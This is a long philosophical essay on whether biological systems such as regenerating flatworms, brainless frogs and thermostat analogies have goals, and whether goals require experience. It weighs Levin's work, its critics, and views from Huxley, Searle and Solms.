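When planarians live in water containing barium, which disrupts the movement of potassium that cells need, their heads degenerate. They then grow new heads that tolerate barium. Levin and Resnik, who consider barium a completely new problem for the worms, explain that the worms do this by making a handful of genes more active. On the set-point reading, the goal is still a working head, and the cells find a new way to reach it.

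It's hard to see how the cells could find the right genes by blind search. If a worm had 20,000 genes and needed to turn up the right five, there would be more than 10^19 sets of five to try. A random search like the homeostat's would never get through them, so the cells must have some way of narrowing the search.

The worms may have an old response to a related problem, such as too much electrical activity, that barium happens to trigger. To test this, experimenters would compare barium with other stresses that have similar effects on cells. If all of them make the same genes more active, the worms are reusing an old response. Experimenters would also need to block each of the genes in turn, because a gene can become more active in a barium-tolerant head without causing the tolerance. They would also have to check whether the cells changed what they were doing or whether the few that already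 tolerated barium survived and multiplied.

Newts with extra sets of chromosomes have larger cells. In papers published in 1945, Gerhard Fankhauser reported that the larvae kept their normal structure by adjusting the number and shape of their cells. The kidney tubules are the clearest example. If a ring of eight cells normally surrounds the tubule's channel, four are enough when each cell is twice as wide. A large enough cell can bend around the channel by itself. Levin and Resnik point out that a single cell does this using its internal skeleton, while a ring of several cells depends on communication between them.

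The set-point reading predicts that a tubule will keep its width even when the cells have to build it differently, but a constant width doesn't prove that the cells store a target width. If the pressure of the fluid inside determines the width, larger cells will form a tubule of the usual size without comparing it to a target. The total amount of tissue might also be limited, so that larger cells would mean fewer cells. To rule out these explanations, an experimenter would have to stretch or narrow a tubule and see whether it returns to its original width after the pressure and the amount of tissue have changed.

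### Results from outside Levin's laboratory

Levin co-authored the octanol, tadpole, frog-leg and barium studies. Fankhauser's newts and the early electrical experiments on flatworms are independent of him, but they support only parts of his case. The newts show that cells can build a normal body in different ways, but provide no evidence about voltage. Marsh and Beams's results suggest that electricity can affect which end becomes the head, but not that a voltage pattern stores this information for the next time the worm is cut.

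*Spontaneous ectopic head formation enables reversal of the body axis polarity*, a more recent study of another flatworm, describes microscopic worms of the species *S. brevipharyngium* that sometimes grow a second head at the rear without any drug. In one experiment, the researchers cut five of these worms and kept the middle pieces, each with a backward-facing head. Three of the pieces kept that head and used it as their new front. When they later reproduced by dividing, the new heads faced the same way. The other two began to reabsorb the head after about 20 hours.

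So a lasting reversal of head and tail doesn't require octanol. Reabsorbing the heads looks more like error correction than anything in the octanol experiments, but if it was, the three worms that kept theirs left the same error uncorrected. This work differs from Durant and colleagues' because the species is different and nobody had blocked the gap junctions.

The most informative repeat would be for another laboratory to treat planarians with octanol, measure the voltage of every worm that looks normal, and predict from the measurements which ones will grow two heads. The researchers would then cut all the worms in plain water. Their predictions would have to be right more than about three-quarters of the time, because guessing "one head" for every worm would be that accurate.

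## Does goal language add anything to a mechanistic explanation?

Suppose two technicians maintain the heating in the same house. One knows that the set point is 20 °C and that the controller uses integral control, which removes any lasting error. The other has never heard of set points but has a complete wiring diagram, in which the dial is just a resistor with a certain value. If asked how warm the house will be when it is −4 °C outside, the first technician can immediately answer 20 °C, while the second must calculate what every part will do to get the same answer.

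Knowing the set point also helps a technician tell a fault from a setting. If the house is at 17 °C, nothing is wrong when the dial is at 17 °C, but something has probably broken when the dial is at 20 °C. When it is 0 °C outside, the heater from the earlier examples supplies 3.4 degrees per hour in both cases, so a technician can't tell them apart by its output. The laws of physics don't help either, since they apply equally to working and broken machines.

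The first technician turns the dial to cool the house to 18 °C at night and leaves the wiring alone. Someone controlling the heater directly would have to supply 3.6 degrees per hour when it is 0 °C outside and 4.6 when it is −5 °C, and adjust the supply whenever the weather changed. Levin and Resnik think the word "goal" is useful in cases like this, where an engineer can leave part of the work to the system instead of micromanaging it.

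But the first technician will sometimes be wrong. Suppose the heater can supply at most 5 degrees of warming per hour. When it is −10 °C outside, holding the house at 20 °C would take 6 degrees per hour, so the house settles at 15 °C. To predict this, the technician has to know the heater's capacity and how fast the house loses heat. The technician also can't tell from the set point how quickly the house will warm up, or whether a fault comes from a stuck valve or a broken sensor.

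A sceptic about goals can accept all this and point out that the dial is part of the mechanism. On this view, the first technician has only learned which part to check first. Engineers have little reason to argue about this, because they installed the dial and can point to it, but biologists have to find out whether an organism has anything like a dial.

*Foundational issues of network models in biology* (Bondi and Bondi, 2026) describes the control of blood sugar in both mechanistic and goal language. In the mechanistic description, cells in the pancreas release insulin when sensors detect a rise in blood sugar, and other cells release glucagon when it falls. In the goal description, the body releases these hormones to keep blood sugar steady. The goal description is easier to remember and predicts the direction of the body's response to a sugary drink or a long fast, but a doctor whose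 patient has stopped producing insulin needs the mechanistic one.

### The case for goals in biology

In *Cognition all the way down*, a 2020 essay in the magazine Aeon, Levin and Daniel Dennett, the philosopher of the intentional stance, argued that biologists should treat cells and tissues as agents with agendas. They wrote that engineers had had "a robust practical science" of mechanisms with purposes since the 1940s and 1950s, and that it was time for biologists to catch up. The science writer Philip Ball, in *A response to ‘Biological agency’*, quotes their explanation that agents "need not be conscious, need not understand, need not have minds". But agents do have to use information to perform tasks, beginning with preserving themselves. An ordinary thermostat, the engineers' most familiar example, doesn't preserve itself, so it would not quite qualify as an agent.

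Levin and Resnik later explained how to judge whether goal language is worth using. They complain that biologists can always explain a discovery in molecular terms afterwards, although knowing the molecules wasn't enough to make the discovery. They don't claim that any of their results conflict with molecular biology, and they expect anyone who looks closely enough at a tissue to find chemistry.

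Levin and Resnik judge a way of thinking by whether it leads to new discoveries, which they admit can take decades to assess, and by how efficiently it lets an experimenter control a system. The second criterion gives quicker results. The experimenter compares the information and effort that went into an intervention with what came out of it. If a simple trigger produces a whole eye in a tadpole, or a day of treatment starts a year and a half of leg growth in a frog, they conclude that the experimenter is working at the right level.

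Efficient control, in which a small input produces a large, organised result, is useful for regrowing a leg, but it is weak evidence of a goal. A system can produce such a result without correcting any errors, as a washing machine does when it runs a whole cycle after somebody presses start.

Discoveries are also hard to interpret, because a mistaken idea can lead to a real discovery. Columbus reached the Americas partly because he thought the Earth was much smaller than it is. Levin and Resnik could reply that they claim only that goal language is useful. But to know how useful it has been, we would need to know what biologists would have discovered without it, given the same time and money.

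Levin and Resnik also argue against always preferring the lowest level of explanation. If molecular explanations are better than explanations in terms of goals, they ask, why stop at molecules? Nobody designs medicines using the physics of quantum foam, and nobody tries to understand a computer program by applying Maxwell's equations to its electrons. This is a good argument against insisting on the lowest level, but there are many levels between electrons and goals. A biologist can study the stiffness of a tissue or the voltage of a cell without attributing goals to either.

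### How much better than blind search?

Chis-Ciure and Levin (2025), in *Cognition All the Way Down 2.0*, try to put a number on biological intelligence. They describe a problem by listing the states a system can be in, the moves it can make, the moves that are physically impossible, how good each state is, and how far ahead the system can look. They then compare the cost of reaching the goal by random moves, B, with the cost that the organism actually pays, A. Their measure of search efficiency is

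K = log10(B/A)

An organism that does no better than chance has K = 0, and each additional point means it is ten times as efficient. Efficiency can be measured by energy use, but both worked examples use time.

The first example is *Dictyostelium*, an amoeba that follows a chemical signal toward food 100 micrometres away, about ten times its own length. Chis-Ciure and Levin estimate the time for a random search as L²/D, where L is the distance and D measures how fast a wandering cell spreads out. With D between 30 and 40 square micrometres per minute, the search takes 15,000 to 20,000 seconds. The amoeba takes about 100 seconds, which is 150 to 200 times as fast, so K is between 2.18 and 2.30. With L²/(2D), another standard formula, K falls to between 1.88 and 2.00.

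The change is small, but both formulas estimate how long a wandering cell takes to get 100 micrometres away in any direction. Finding one particular patch of food would take longer, so K could also be higher. Still, the estimate is at least roughly tied to measurements researchers can make of how cells move with and without a signal to follow.

The second example depends much more on assumptions. It concerns the flatworms that lose their heads in water containing barium and then grow heads that tolerate it. About 2,700 of the worms' gene transcripts became either more active or less active in the new heads. Chis-Ciure and Levin suppose that tolerance requires changing exactly ten of these, which can be chosen in about 5.6 × 10^27 ways. They imagine 100,000 stem cells, each trying one new combination every 30 hours. At that rate, trying every combination would take about 6 × 10^27 seconds.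 The worms need 37 days, or 3.2 million seconds, so K is about 21.

The result depends almost entirely on the assumption of ten genes, which Chis-Ciure and Levin call very conservative. The table repeats their calculation with smaller numbers of genes.

| Genes that have to change | Time for the blind search | K |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | About 1.9 × 10^20 years | 21 |
| 3 | About 112 years | 3.0 |
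| 2 | About 46 days | 0.1 |
| 1 | At most 30 hours | −1.5 |

If two genes are enough, the worms do barely better than chance, and if one is enough, they do worse. Experimenters will have to block the genes, one at a time and in combination, to find out which row is right.

Chis-Ciure and Levin acknowledge that K "is only as good as the null model", meaning the blind search they compare the organism with. They think it is a virtue that researchers using K have to state their assumptions. That seems right, and it lets anyone recalculate the table. But even an accurate K wouldn't distinguish a clever search from an inherited response to some similar poison, because K could be just as high for either.

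A marble rolling into a bowl can also score well. Suppose it starts at the rim, 100 steps from the bottom, and rolls straight down. A marble that moved up or down at random, and turned back at the rim, would take 100², or 10,000, steps on average. The real marble is therefore 100 times as efficient and has K = 2, about the same as the amoeba. Chis-Ciure and Levin require the blind search to respect the same physical constraints as the real one, so they could object that a marble can't move uphill at random because of gravity. But the amoeba's chemistry also limits where it goes, so calculating its K requires deciding which of its chemical reactions are constraints on the search and which are part of its skill at searching.

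### "A concept without a research program"

DiFrisco and Gawne (2025), in *Biological agency*, argue that talk of agency has contributed nothing to experimental biology. They mainly object to the claim that all organisms have a capacity for goal-directed activity and self-determination that neither mechanisms nor natural selection can explain. Levin and Resnik don't make that claim, since they expect to find a mechanism behind every goal, but several of the objections also apply to them.

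One objection to goal language is that natural selection already explains why organisms seem to have goals. Finding a mate or fighting an infection helped their ancestors leave descendants, and physiologists can explain how the relevant parts work. DiFrisco and Gawne see nothing left for agency to explain, except in people and perhaps some other animals that can represent goals in their minds.

Ball replies that agency is something to be explained and doesn't compete with either kind of explanation. Photosynthesis is a real process even though it consists of molecules absorbing light and passing on electrons. We can also predict from natural selection that foxes will chase hares, but not whether a particular fox will chase a particular hare, or which way the hare will turn. Ball thinks a theory of agency could aim to explain how an animal combines its hunger, its fears and the terrain into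 a decision.

This is a good defence of the claim that agency exists, but DiFrisco and Gawne asked how biologists could use the concept. The word "photosynthesis" is useful partly because botanists can measure the light and carbon dioxide a leaf takes in and the oxygen it gives off. Ball describes what a theory of agency might achieve but doesn't provide one.

DiFrisco and Gawne also object that nobody can detect a goal apart from the behaviour it is supposed to explain. If a stem cell dies instead of becoming a mature cell, was dying its goal? All animals tend toward death from many starting points, but it isn't useful to say they are aiming at it. Nor can we identify an animal's goals by what seems good for it. Males of *Antechinus*, a genus of small marsupials, mate so frantically that they die soon afterwards, while males that experimenters keep away from females live longer. We have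 to count offspring to find out whether the behaviour is adaptive.

DiFrisco and Gawne reasonably ask for a detectable feature that identifies a system's goal independently of what the system ends up doing, and they doubt that anyone can provide one without referring to natural selection. The thermostat partly answers them, because a dial set to 20 °C is such a feature. A technician can read the dial while the house is still at 12 °C, even on the thermostat that a storm assembled by chance. For flatworms, the question is whether the voltage pattern works like a dial, so experiments that would put the pattern and the body in conflict are especially important.

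Their example of wound healing raises a different problem. They say that "the body pursues the goal of healing" can't be used to predict when healing will fail or to explain why. Mechanistic accounts can, because researchers know many of the signals that control clotting, inflammation and the growth of new tissue. But the technicians also use the goal and the mechanism for different purposes. They identify 17 °C as a failure by comparing it with the set point, and the wiring diagram helps them explain it. Goal language would be inadequate only if biologists used it in place of a mechanistic explanation.

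Another question is whether explanations above the level of molecules need goals. In a nerve cell, proteins called ion channels affect the voltage of the whole cell, which in turn opens and closes the channels. DiFrisco and Gawne point out that this is an ordinary mechanism, which experimenters study by changing one variable and measuring another. Ball agrees, and so presumably would Levin and Resnik. But this agreement about mechanisms makes it less clear what the two sides are arguing about. Quanta Magazine (2026) reports the worry that saying organisms have agency may only restate what scientists have always known.

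DiFrisco told Quanta Magazine that agency is a psychological concept, traditionally applied to human behaviour, and the article raises the concern that using the term throughout biology will suggest that all life has a hidden self-awareness. Ball answers that calling agency psychological settles the argument by definition. He has a point, since "force" and "work" also began as words for what people do. But physicists made those words precise by specifying how to measure them, and biologists would have to do the same for "agency".

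Levin often says that agency and cognition come in degrees, which is supposed to help explain how they evolved. DiFrisco and Gawne compare this to saying that the wingless ancestors of birds could fly a little, which wouldn't explain flight. Chis-Ciure and Levin's measure of search efficiency is one possible reply, because researchers can calculate even a small amount of it, whereas a wingless dinosaur's flight would be zero. But if a marble also has some search efficiency, the measure can't by itself show that an amoeba has a little of the agency or cognition that people have.

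### Moving genes, tissues and beehives

Bourrat and Barron (2026), in *Agency, goal directedness, and the levels of biological organization*, distinguish whether a system is the kind of thing that could have a goal from whether it is useful to explain what the system does by mentioning one. These arguments often combine the two questions.

To answer the first question, they imagine moving something elsewhere in its normal environment. If it can maintain itself and reproduce for a while without anyone fitting it into a particular position, it is a candidate for having goals, though they don't claim that every candidate has them. If it survives only as a part in the right place, any goal probably belongs to the larger system.

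| What is moved | What would happen | Candidate? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Human gene | Elsewhere in the nucleus, the cell generally wouldn't copy it. Outside the nucleus, damage would go unrepaired and the cell might destroy it. | No |
| Human chromosome | The cell could copy it inside the nucleus but not outside. | Only within the nucleus |
| Autonomous retrotransposon, a stretch of DNA that codes for the proteins needed to copy it | It could make copies of itself elsewhere in the genome. | Yes |
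| Cell | Single-celled organisms would survive and multiply. Many body cells would survive for a time, but long motor neurons wouldn't. | Usually |
| Tissue or organ | It would generally die unless somebody connected it to a blood supply and, for organs, to other systems too. | Poor |
| Animal, plant or fungus | It would usually survive and reproduce. | Yes |
| Insect colony | It would often prosper. Beekeepers regularly move whole hives. | Yes |

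Whether something has goals doesn't settle whether goal language helps explain it. A heart is a poor candidate for having goals, but "the heart is for pumping blood" is often all that a student needs, whereas a full mechanical account would fill a book. Evolutionary biologists likewise predict a great deal by treating a gene as if it were trying to make copies of itself. A bacterium is a good candidate for having goals, but describing the proteins that detect each sugar may be a more useful way to explain how it switches from digesting glucose to digesting lactose.

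Bourrat and Barron warn that goal explanations can also mislead. Biologists once saw worker bees as the queen's servants, whose purpose was to look after her young. This short, memorable explanation concealed a more complicated situation, in which the workers collectively control the queen. Similarly, in the 1960s some biologists explained animals' behaviour as serving the good of the species, and critics replied that this ignored selection acting on individuals.

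The bee example shows that a goal explanation shouldn't be trusted just because it is simple. It also counts against DiFrisco and Gawne's view that attributing goals is arbitrary. Biologists learned by studying bees that "the workers serve the queen" was wrong, which they couldn't have done if every attribution were equally good.

Bourrat and Barron's test would exclude a thermostat. Someone can move it to another wall and rewire it, but it won't repair itself or produce smaller thermostats. They confine their test to biology, so this isn't an objection to it, but it suggests that their question is close to Jonas's, whether a system has goals of its own, while the technician asks only what the system maintains.

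The test also gives different results for two of Levin's experiments. A piece from the middle of a flatworm can grow into a complete worm in plain water, so it seems to be a good candidate for having a goal of its own. But the stump of a frog's leg would die if somebody cut it off and put it in a pond. Bourrat and Barron would probably say that any goal of regrowing the leg belongs to the frog, not the stump. They would still allow an experimenter to treat the stump as if it had that goal, as long as this helps predict what it does.

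### A contest between models

A fair comparison would give several teams the same problem, such as making two-headed flatworms grow back with one head. Half the teams would use goal models, which specify a target shape, how cells detect their distance from it, and how to change the target. The others would model signals and pathways without any targets. Every team would have the same budget and starting data, and would record its predictions before the experiments. The teams would then exchange methods for a second problem, so that a few talented people couldn't decide the result.

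The judges could score predictions by the probability each team gave to what happened, with a penalty equal to the negative base-2 logarithm of that probability. In the octanol experiments, about a quarter of the normal-looking worms grew two heads after the next cut. A team that gives every such worm a 25% chance of two heads gets an average penalty of 0.81 bits per worm. If another team makes a definite prediction for each worm with 90% confidence and is right 90% of the time, its average penalty is 0.47 bits. The judges would weigh this improvement against the effort it required, including the hours of work and the number of things the team had to measure in each worm.

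The judges would also have to test whether the goal language improved the predictions. A model in which cells "remember" a target shape might make the same predictions as one in which their voltage has two stable states. The judges could rewrite each goal model without words such as "target" and "error" and run it again. If the predictions stay the same, those words added nothing to the model's accuracy, although they may have helped the team think of the model sooner.

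Choosing the problem in advance would leave out the discoveries that Levin and Resnik care about most, so each team could also propose its own experiment and predict a result that the other teams consider unlikely. A goal team might predict that worms will remove a grafted extra head if their voltage pattern stays normal. If the worms do, and the pathway teams had predicted they wouldn't, goal language would have contributed something missing from the other models.

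## Can there be goals without experience?

A frog with no brain can still wipe acid off its leg. The German physiologist Eduard Pflüger published the classic experiment in his 1853 book on the sensory functions of the spinal cord, *Die sensorischen Functionen des Rückenmarks der Wirbelthiere*. *The Curious Case of the Decapitated Frog* (Klein, 2016) describes how later students repeated it. They destroyed a frog's brain, hung the animal from a hook and touched its thigh with paper dipped in acetic acid. The frog raised one foot and wiped the acid away. They rinsed the frog, waited five minutes, cut off that foot and applied the acid again. The frog typically wiped with the other foot, or rubbed its thigh against any surface within reach, rather than waving the stump.

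The frog shows plasticity, since it reaches the same end by different means. Pflüger thought it was also conscious. He concluded that the spinal cord produces its own consciousness, separate from the brain's, so cutting through the neck might leave two conscious things instead of one.

The philosopher Rudolf Lotze replied that the frog's nerves could have learned these movements while the brain was still there. But Klein points out that if somebody lays a brainless frog on its back, holds one leg straight up and puts acid on that leg, the frog raises its other leg into the same odd position and wipes. Few frogs can have practised this. Lotze didn't need to suppose that they had, because circuits that respond to the position of the legs could cope with a new posture, just as a thermostat can compensate for a window being opened for the first time.

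In 1980 the Soviet researchers Fukson, Berkinblit and Feldman found that the spinal cord takes account of posture in spinal frogs, in which a cut separates the cord from the brain. When they irritated a spot on the skin of a forelimb and moved the forelimb to different positions, the hind foot went to where the spot was. The spot on the skin was the same each time, so the cord must also have used information about the forelimb's position.

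The frog can also correct a wipe that has already started. Kargo and Giszter (2000), in *Rapid Correction of Aimed Movements by Summation of Force-Field Primitives*, studied how the leg gets around an obstacle in its path, and found that the correction begins during the movement. In *Afferent Roles in Hindlimb Wipe-Reflex Trajectories* (2000), which used 45 spinal frogs, cutting the sensory nerves from the wiping leg made it set off in a different direction, overshoot and miss. So signals from the leg help to aim it. (The springiness of the leg also steadies it after a push, much as a bowl steadies a marble.)

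These experiments explain a good deal about how the frog wipes, but people who think the spinal cord feels the acid would have predicted the same results as people who think it doesn't.

### One behaviour, two conclusions

The nineteenth-century experimenters disagreed about the facts for a while, mainly because some reported only that a frog was "decapitated" and not how much of its brain they had removed. In 1869 Friedrich Goltz described a frog that swam up under an inverted jar, went back down until it was clear of the rim, and then swam to the surface. A frog probably needs its medulla, the lowest part of the brain, to swim at all. But in 1871 William Rutherford reported that a frog still changes feet when the cut is below the medulla. Klein observes that people readily agreed about such facts once experimenters could repeat the results.

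They disagreed about what the facts proved. Pflüger's chief ally in Britain was the critic and physiologist George Henry Lewes, who argued that a choice of means is the best outward sign of sensation and will. He said that if we accept this sign, we must accept it in brainless frogs too, and that if we reject it, we have no reason to think whole animals feel anything.

Lewes supported the point with an experiment on a frog whose spinal cord he had cut halfway down the back. When he irritated the front of the frog, it crawled with its forelegs and dragged its hind legs. When he irritated the hind part, the hind legs tried to crawl and the forelegs didn't move. He argued that if the hind legs' inaction in the first case proved that they had no will, then the forelegs' inaction in the second proved that the forelegs had none either, even though they were still connected to the brain.

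In *On the Hypothesis that Animals Are Automata, and Its History*, the biologist T. H. Huxley (1874) drew the opposite conclusion from the frog. He started with a man whose spinal cord has been severed in the middle of the back. The man can't feel his feet being burned, but tickling his soles makes his legs draw up vigorously. Huxley inferred that the lower part of the man's cord isn't conscious, and that a frog's probably isn't either. He granted that a whole frog that could reason would act no more purposively than this one, yet he called it "a mere insensible machine" that was not acting from purpose. He therefore needed two senses of "purpose", one for how the frog moves and another for what he thought the frog lacked.

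Huxley's argument has a gap. The man who says he feels nothing in his feet is speaking with the part of his nervous system above the cut. If the part below had feelings of its own, they would go unreported. Huxley admitted that logic could not rule out such feelings, but he thought we should treat a consciousness that never appears as if it didn't exist.

William James thought that arguments of this kind could "eat each other up to all eternity". According to Klein, no experiment ended the dispute. Physiologists who looked for mechanical reflexes kept making discoveries, and by 1911 Walter Cannon could tell students in a textbook, with hardly any argument, that purposive movements are not necessarily intended. The success of that research is a good reason to explain the frog's wiping without mentioning feelings, but a much weaker reason to believe that the frog has no feelings.

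### Meaning, cause and evidence

"Goals need experience" can be a claim about the meaning of the word "goal", about what causes behaviour, or about evidence.

If experience is part of the meaning of "goal", an unfelt goal is impossible, like a married bachelor. If experience is a cause, it helps to produce the behaviour, as when feeling cold makes somebody close the window. If the connection is evidential, goal-directed behaviour is a sign of experience. Klein illustrates this with Bertrand Russell's comparison to a library catalogue. A card in the catalogue is a good sign that a book is on the shelf, although the card sometimes stays there when a reader has borrowed the book. The card doesn't put the book on the shelf, and it isn't part of what "on the shelf" means.

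One can accept any of these claims without the others. Huxley believed that animals are conscious but compared their consciousness to a locomotive's steam-whistle, which has no effect on the engine. On this view, experience doesn't cause behavior, but behavior can still be evidence of experience. If the whistle tends to accompany a running engine, someone who sees the engine running has reason to expect the whistle.

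Definitions can also make the evidence look stronger than it is. *On the Perceptive Power of the Spinal Chord*, a report of similar frog experiments, seems to treat perception as the ability to regulate movements to achieve a goal. Under that definition, both a brainless frog and a thermostat perceive, but that doesn't show whether either feels anything.

The frog's wiping is evidence of feeling only if it is more likely when the cord feels than when it doesn't. Suppose the frog would change feet with probability 0.9 if its cord feels the acid, and 0.3 if it doesn't. Then seeing the frog change feet triples the odds that the cord feels. If the probability is 0.9 either way, the odds don't change. In 1853 it was reasonable to doubt that an unfeeling mechanism could adjust its movements so well. The better we understand how circuits in the cord use the position of the legs, the harder that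 doubt is to maintain. This weakens Pflüger's evidence that the cord feels, but it isn't evidence that the cord feels nothing.

The same reasoning offers a way out of Lewes's dilemma. We have reasons to think other people feel things besides the fact that they choose means to ends. Each of us knows that we feel things ourselves, and other people have brains like ours and talk about similar feelings. A frog's spinal cord has much less in common with us.

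It is harder to test whether experience is a cause. Huxley argued that it isn't, since a frog hops and swims "quite as well without consciousness". But by his own account, a frog without the front part of its brain sits still and will starve rather than feed itself, although it swallows food placed in its mouth. So it has lost something it needs for seeking food, which might be the experience of hunger or unfelt machinery removed in the same operation.

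Huxley's human case has a similar problem. A French sergeant with a head wound had spells of fifteen to thirty hours in which pins and electric shocks produced no sign of pain. During one spell he smoked a cigarette and then looked for his tobacco pouch, which somebody had taken away. He ignored the pouch when it was under his nose, but when somebody put it in his hand he seized it and rolled another cigarette. If he had no experience during these spells, he was pursuing a goal without it, but Huxley conceded that nobody could prove whether he had any.

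### Searle's Connection Principle

Searle (1990), in *Consciousness, explanatory inversion, and cognitive science*, argued for a "Connection Principle", which holds that an unconscious mental state can be about something only if it could, in principle, become conscious. This allows for ordinary unconscious beliefs, such as a sleeping woman's belief that Paris is in France, which could come to mind when she wakes. The principle excludes the rules that some cognitive scientists think the brain follows in seeing or speaking, if nobody could ever become aware of following them.

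The argument depends on what Searle calls aspectual shape, which means that we always think of a thing in some particular way. Someone who has never heard of chemistry can want water without wanting H₂O, though any glass that satisfies one desire satisfies the other. We can't tell how he thinks of the contents by watching which glass he picks up. This is a serious difficulty for anyone who identifies goals from behaviour alone, as in the case of the torpedo that was heading for both a ship and its engine room. Searle thinks we have no notion of what it is for a state to really have one of these aspects except through its connection with consciousness.

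On this view, a circuit causes the frog's wiping, which is useful to the animal, but nothing in the spinal cord represents the acid as something to get rid of. Searle compares this with how Darwin's theory replaced purposes in nature with a mechanism and an account of what a trait does for survival. The same explanation applies to a thermostat, except that its function comes from the people who use it.

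Fodor and Lepore, in *What Is The Connection Principle?*, complain that Searle's only argument is that he can't think of anything other than consciousness that would separate real aboutness from the fake kind. Other philosophers have proposed candidates, including a history of learning (Dretske) and a history of selection (Millikan). It also isn't clear that consciousness always settles what a mental state is about. A thirsty baby feels something unpleasant, but the feeling may not settle whether the baby wants water, milk or just relief.

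In *Consciousness and accessibility*, Block doubts that many cognitive scientists care whether such deeply unconscious states count as mental. An engineer could respond similarly to Searle. A better objection to replacing the frog's goal with a mechanism and a function is that a clock has both too, yet it doesn't find another way to show the time if somebody removes one of its hands. Searle still needs a word for what the frog does and the clock doesn't, and "goal-directed" is the usual one.

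### Aboutness that comes from experience

Searle's idea belongs to a family of theories that, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Phenomenal Intentionality* (2016), hold that experience is the source of aboutness. The case for them begins with ordinary seeing. Terence Horgan and John Tienson point out that when you look at a red pen on a table, the red appears as the colour of an object at a certain place in a room, not as a bare sensation. Having exactly that experience would seem to be enough to represent a red object.

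This supports the modest claim that some aboutness comes from experience. A few philosophers, including David Pitt and Angela Mendelovici, hold that all aboutness consists of experience, which makes it hard to explain a belief that nobody is currently thinking about. The more common view is that every state with aboutness either consists of experience or gets its aboutness at least partly from states that do.

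Supporters of the common view disagree about states like those in the frog's cord. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that Horgan and Tienson accept that some unconscious processes a person could never notice are about something, while Searle denies this. Uriah Kriegel thinks a state without experience can be about something if an ideally rational interpreter would interpret it as being about that thing, in which case the experience is the interpreter's. Others suggest that some processes in us may involve experiences we are unaware of. This resembles Lewes's idea of a second consciousness in the spine and is just as hard to test.

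Even the common view covers only states that actually exist, so its supporters can accept that some other possible creature might have aboutness without experience. They also aren't committed to any view about goals unless pursuing a goal requires a state that represents it. They might say that the mark on a thermostat's dial means 20 °C only because people read it that way. On that view, if a storm assembled a thermostat by chance and nobody had ever read its dial, the mark would mean nothing, but the thermostat would still bring the room back to 20 °C after somebody opened a window.

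### Life as concern, and feeling as a gauge

In *Mind in Life* (2007), the philosopher Evan Thompson ties goals to being alive. Like Moreno and Mossio, he and other "enactive" theorists start from the fact that living things maintain themselves. Sugar in a pond is only a chemical until there is a bacterium that can live on it, and then it is food. So even the simplest organism has a point of view from which some things are good and others bad, which the theorists call a form of concern. Like Jonas, who wrote about need, they can explain why a result matters to an organism.

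But concern in this sense isn't obviously felt. Thompson has treated it as an open question whether all living things have feelings. The enactive view therefore makes life part of the meaning of "goal", and includes experience only if living already involves it. The frog fits this view fairly well, because acid damages its skin and wiping protects it. The goal would belong to the animal rather than to its spinal cord, since a cord on its own doesn't keep itself alive. A frog cut below the medulla can't breathe on its own, so it is a poor example of self-maintenance, yet it still switches feet when it wipes. This suggests that concern better explains why frogs evolved to wipe off acid than how this frog does it.

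In *The Hidden Spring* (2021), the neuropsychologist Mark Solms argues that feeling is how an organism registers its own needs. Falling behind on a need feels bad and catching up feels good. We breathe without noticing until carbon dioxide builds up, and then we feel that we are suffocating and act. Solms thinks feeling is useful because an animal has needs, such as air, food and sleep, that it can't add together, and it often has to choose between them in situations for which it has no ready response. From the feeling, it can tell which need is urgent and whether what it is trying is working.

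On Solms's account, experience causes some goal pursuit. For a person fighting for breath, this is more plausible than Huxley's view that consciousness affects the body no more than a steam whistle affects a locomotive's machinery. But the account doesn't imply that experience is part of every goal. Solms holds that the body regulates blood pressure without our feeling it, and that we feel suffocation when the body departs from a level it was already maintaining, so the level must exist before the feeling does.

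Solms locates the source of feeling in the upper brainstem. A spinal frog has lost its connection to that region, so it should feel nothing when it wipes. Huxley's starving frog is harder for Solms to explain, because it had lost only the front of its brain and should still have felt hunger. He could answer that the operation removed whatever a frog needs to turn hunger into a search for food. If so, feeling hungry isn't enough to make an animal pursue food.

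### What the system would do

Defining goals by how a system responds to disturbances avoids most of the dispute over experience. A system is directed toward an end if, over some stated range of disturbances, its activity would change in ways that bring it to that end or back toward it. To apply this definition to the frog, an experimenter names the end, an acid-free patch of skin, and lists the disturbances: a held leg, a missing foot, a forelimb in a new position, an obstacle. The experimenter then records where the foot goes and whether the acid comes off. Pflüger and Huxley could have agreed on this record even though they disagreed about whether the frog was conscious.

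The definition still leaves unclear which corrections count as goal-directed, since a marble also returns to the bottom of a bowl. Requiring experience would exclude the marble only if we already knew that marbles feel nothing.

The table applies each view to the spinal frog and an ordinary thermostat. Where a view's supporters didn't discuss a case, the entry follows from what they held.

| View | Role of experience | Spinal frog | Thermostat |
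| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pflüger and Lewes | Goal-directed behaviour is evidence of it | It changes feet, so its cord feels | It has only one means of warming the room, so it shows no choice of means |
| Huxley | Neither a cause of behaviour nor something that behaviour proves | Purposive movement without feeling | The same |
| Searle | Part of what it is for a state to be about anything | A mechanism with a useful effect, and no goal in the strict sense | The same, with a function that comes from its users |
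| Phenomenal intentionality | The source of aboutness | Supporters disagree about such unconscious states | The dial gets its meaning from people |
| Enactive view | Left open, since the requirement is life | The wiping serves a living animal | No goal, because it doesn't maintain itself |
| Solms | A cause of some goal pursuit | Regulation without feeling | Regulation without feeling |
| Definition by disturbance | None | Goal-directed | Goal-directed |

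Someone who thinks real goals must be felt can refuse to say the frog has a goal without changing any prediction about what it will do. So experiments on frogs can't refute this claim about what "goal" means, but they don't support it either. By contrast, Solms's claim about causes could turn out to be wrong for some kinds of behaviour and right for others.

The definition by disturbance leaves out much of what people mean when they talk about their own purposes. Even the 1943 paper began with our awareness of voluntary activity. A woman who gets up to close a window may feel the cold, know why she is getting up, and mind if the window is stuck. She can also decide that the fresh air is worth it and sit down again. The thermostat shares with her only the tendency to bring the room back to 20 °C, and the frog shares even less, since it has lost the ability to do almost anything except respond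 to a touch. If minding, or changing one's plans for a reason, requires experience, then some human purposes couldn't exist without it, although the thermostat's goal could.

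## Can the framework stay neutral about panpsychism?

A heating engineer who says that a thermostat's goal is 20 °C doesn't seem to be saying anything about whether it feels cold. But thermostats are a standard example in the debate about panpsychism, because the philosopher David Chalmers used one to ask how simple a thing could be and still have experience.

### Chalmers's thermostat

In *The Conscious Mind* (1996), Chalmers suggested that information might connect physical processes with experience. He used Gregory Bateson's definition of information as a difference that makes a difference. A light switch can stop in any number of positions, but the lamp responds only to whether the switch is up or down, so the switch has two information states. Colour experiences vary along three dimensions, and Chalmers argued that the brain processes behind them must vary in the same three ways, since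 people can compare colours and report the differences. He proposed that information has both a physical and an experienced side.

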